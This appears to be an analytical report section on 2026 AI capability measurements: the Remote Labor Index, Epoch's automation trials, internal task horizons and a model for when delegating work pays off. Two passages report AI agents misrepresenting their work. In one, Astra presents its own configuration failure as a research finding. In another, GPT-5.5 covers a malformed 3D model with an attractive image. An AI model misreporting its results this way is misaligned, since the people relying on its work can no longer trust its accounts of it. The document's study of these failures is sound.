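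Measurements of software work give some support for a jump in 2026. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) saw faster progress that year but no very large jumps, even though developers had greatly expanded reinforcement learning. After METR published capability scores for Anthropic's models in November 2026, the forum user dprkay redrew the graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and read the scores as fitting a jump when the Mythos models arrived, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. METR argues in its assessment against a jump alone. Few models were available, which makes it hard to tell a jump from a bend in the trend.

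### From 6 freelance projects to 99

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, including architecture, video animation and data analysis. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects total more than 6,000 hours of professional work, worth over $140,000. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good.

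The best agent achieved 2.5% when Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025) introduced the index. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives results up to mid-2026, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives newer ones.

| Developer | Earlier model | Mid-2026 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2: 2.5% | GPT-5.5: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: about 21% |
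| Anthropic | Opus 4.6: 4.2% | Fable 5: 15.8% | Fable 5.2: 41.3% |

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 also scored about 21%. These rates grew very quickly, but they passed through intermediate values. The best agent in October 2025 matched professionals on 6 projects, and Fable 5.2 did so on about 99. Individual projects may still have gone abruptly from unachievable to achievable. Fable 5.2 still did not match professionals on about 141 projects.

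The time professionals needed did not predict which projects agents could do. Success rates were flat or slightly higher on longer projects. Agents still could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but could finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. The time horizon therefore fits this index poorly, though it works well for software.

Changes in the test setup also contributed to the rise. For its mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents standard coding tools, a full desktop with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised each result and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two new models, because its tokens cost more. Comparing these three models with each other is fairer than comparing them with older ones,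 but it does not separate the effect of Fable 5 itself from the effect of its larger budget.

Scores also depend on the judge. An automated judge calibrated on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. A judge had to open the 3D model in the right program to catch this.

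Even a very high automation rate would not mean that agents could replace freelancers. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the projects are well defined and relatively self-contained, whereas whole jobs are not.

### Epoch AI's attempt to automate its own work

Epoch AI tested models on tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results against the standards it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round by meeting 65% of the criteria on average, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

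Some of the failures involved judgement more than technical skill. Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models but set their token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's house style to follow but still produced a cluttered chart.

Hong (2026) published the results of the next round on 17 November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which reports that none of six models met the employee standard. On average, GPT-6.2 Astra met 65% of the criteria and Fable 5.2 met 82%, although the two have similar scores on Epoch's capability index.

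A score of 65% or 82% includes partial credit, but an employer needs work that is acceptable as a whole. Suppose a task has 20 criteria and a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. Its chance of meeting all 20 is 0.02% if the chance per criterion is 65%, 2% if it is 82%, and 54% if it is 97%. Real failures probably cluster on the hard criteria, so the model may need to improve on only a few of them.

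Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The remaining tasks are therefore those that models cannot yet do. This makes progress look slower than it is, so a fair record would count chart-making as a success.

### Task lengths inside OpenAI and Google

Ramez Naam, a futurist and novelist, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work. He compares these forecasts with figures on how agents perform inside OpenAI and Google, taken from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) and Google's documentation for a Gemini 4 model.

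Naam used time horizons at an 80% success rate. Horizons estimated from capability scores for OpenAI's and Google's own models were 33 and 41 times the companies' respective internal figures. A similar estimate for the best model available on 1 September was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Naam also notes that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

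Critics replied that the capability index might be the wrong basis for the comparison, that Anthropic might be far ahead of the other companies, and that some tasks in the internal data might be impossible. A lead for Anthropic could help explain the ratio of 133, but not the ratio of 33, which compares OpenAI's internal figure with an estimate for OpenAI's own models.

A few impossible requests can greatly shorten an agent's measured 80% horizon while having little effect on its 50% horizon. Suppose that 15% of requests, whatever their length, cannot be completed because of missing data or a mistaken premise. To succeed 80% of the time overall, an agent would have to complete 94% of the rest. Under METR's logistic curve with a β of 1, its measured 80% horizon would be a quarter as long as if every request were possible. If 19% of requests were impossible, it would be a twentieth as long,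 and if more than 20% were, no agent could reach 80% on tasks of any length.

Another possible reason is that real tasks of the same length vary more in difficulty. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help. With an 80% horizon of 12 minutes and a β of 1, the curve would predict only about 21% at three hours. Success seems to fall more slowly with length on OpenAI's internal tasks than on METR's, as it would if the internal tasks were a mix of easy and hard ones. This comparison is rough because the two figures may not cover quite the same work. Success also depended on the kind of work. Agents handled 79% of checks on training runs but only about 25% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models.

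Errors in METR's human times are too small to close the gap. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. The estimated pace of doubling changed by less than 10%.

Forecasts have also been too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a 50% time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. The best measured model at the time managed about five hours, and a model released two and a half months after it reached about 12 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). That estimate's uncertainty range was 5.3 to 66 hours, but Cotra concluded that the forecast was much too conservative.

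Naam's figures are good evidence that benchmark horizons do not carry over directly to everyday research, but weaker evidence that progress there is slow. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that success rates inside OpenAI generally rose in several difficulty categories between January and July. People still had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

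### New tools, larger budgets and specialised training

Users get a model together with its tools, so they benefit when the tools improve, but better tools also make it harder to tell how much the model itself improved. At launch, OpenAI reported that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of interactive reasoning. MindStudio points out that Astra used an adapter that preserved its reasoning between steps, while the older models in OpenAI's chart ran under less favourable conditions. The chart therefore overstates how much of the gain came from the model. The test's organisers still called the result a genuine step change in interactive reasoning.

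The amount of computing a model uses on a task can matter as much as a new release. On Artificial Analysis' current index, Astra scores 43 at its lowest effort setting and 57 at its highest, which takes six times as long per task. Fable 5.2 scores 65, but *Fable 5.2 tops the benchmark but runs at batch speed* (O'Shei, 2026) notes that it took 45 minutes and cost $26.54 per task. At its highest setting, Astra took 19 minutes and cost $6.24. The eight-point difference between the models is smaller than the 14 points Astra gains from more effort.

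Training on one kind of task can produce a jump that does not extend to others. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* compares Astra's 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, with its 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws found in the previous three months. Astra may have been familiar with the older flaws, or the newer ones may be harder. Familiarity is less likely to explain Astra's result on Zero Energy, because AISI had built that network recently. Astra could still have had more training in cyberattacks generally, so the gain could be real but limited to that kind of task.

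Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, so jumps may be more common in fields such as mathematics, coding and security. METR's November tests, by Kinniment and colleagues, fit this pattern. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that gains on some abilities remained exponential, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. Models also designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of those tests useful.

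To separate these causes, a tester would have to run the old and new models with the same tools, the same spending limit and a fresh set of tasks, and then run both again with the newest tools. Few of the comparisons above come close to this.

### When handing over a task starts to pay

A modest improvement can also reverse a user's decision about whether to use a model at all. Suppose a job costs T to do yourself, and trying a model and checking its work costs c. The model succeeds with probability s, and if it fails, you do the whole job yourself:

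expected cost of delegating = c + (1 − s) × T

This is less than T when

s > c/T

If prompting a model and checking its work takes half as long as doing the job yourself, delegating saves time on average once the model succeeds more than half the time. The table shows this for a four-hour job with two hours of prompting and checking.

| Success rate | Expected time if you delegate | Better choice |
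|---|---|---|
| 45% | 4 hours 12 minutes | Do it yourself |
| 50% | 4 hours | No difference |
| 60% | 3 hours 36 minutes | Delegate |
| 95% | 2 hours 12 minutes | Delegate |

A rise in the success rate from 45% to 60% reverses the decision, although the model has not become dramatically more reliable. Someone with many similar jobs might go from never using the model to using it for all of them. Willison describes a similar change in late 2025, when his coding agent began to need few enough corrections to save him time. The benefit is zero at the threshold and grows steadily with the success rate, so a sudden rise in use can come with a small initial gain in productivity.

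The threshold is lower when checking takes little effort. If automatic tests reduce c to 5% of T, delegation is worthwhile at any success rate above 5%. Programmers can therefore benefit from a model long before people whose work takes careful reading to check. A low success rate can also be enough for an attacker who can easily make many attempts without being noticed, so a model can be dangerous even if it succeeds so rarely that 12 runs might not include a success.

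Undetected mistakes raise the success rate needed to make delegation worthwhile. If the user misses one failure in five, and each missed failure costs five times as much as the job, the average cost of a failure rises from T to 1.8T. With c still at half of T, delegation is then worthwhile only above a success rate of about 72%, so the improvement from 45% to 60% would no longer be enough.
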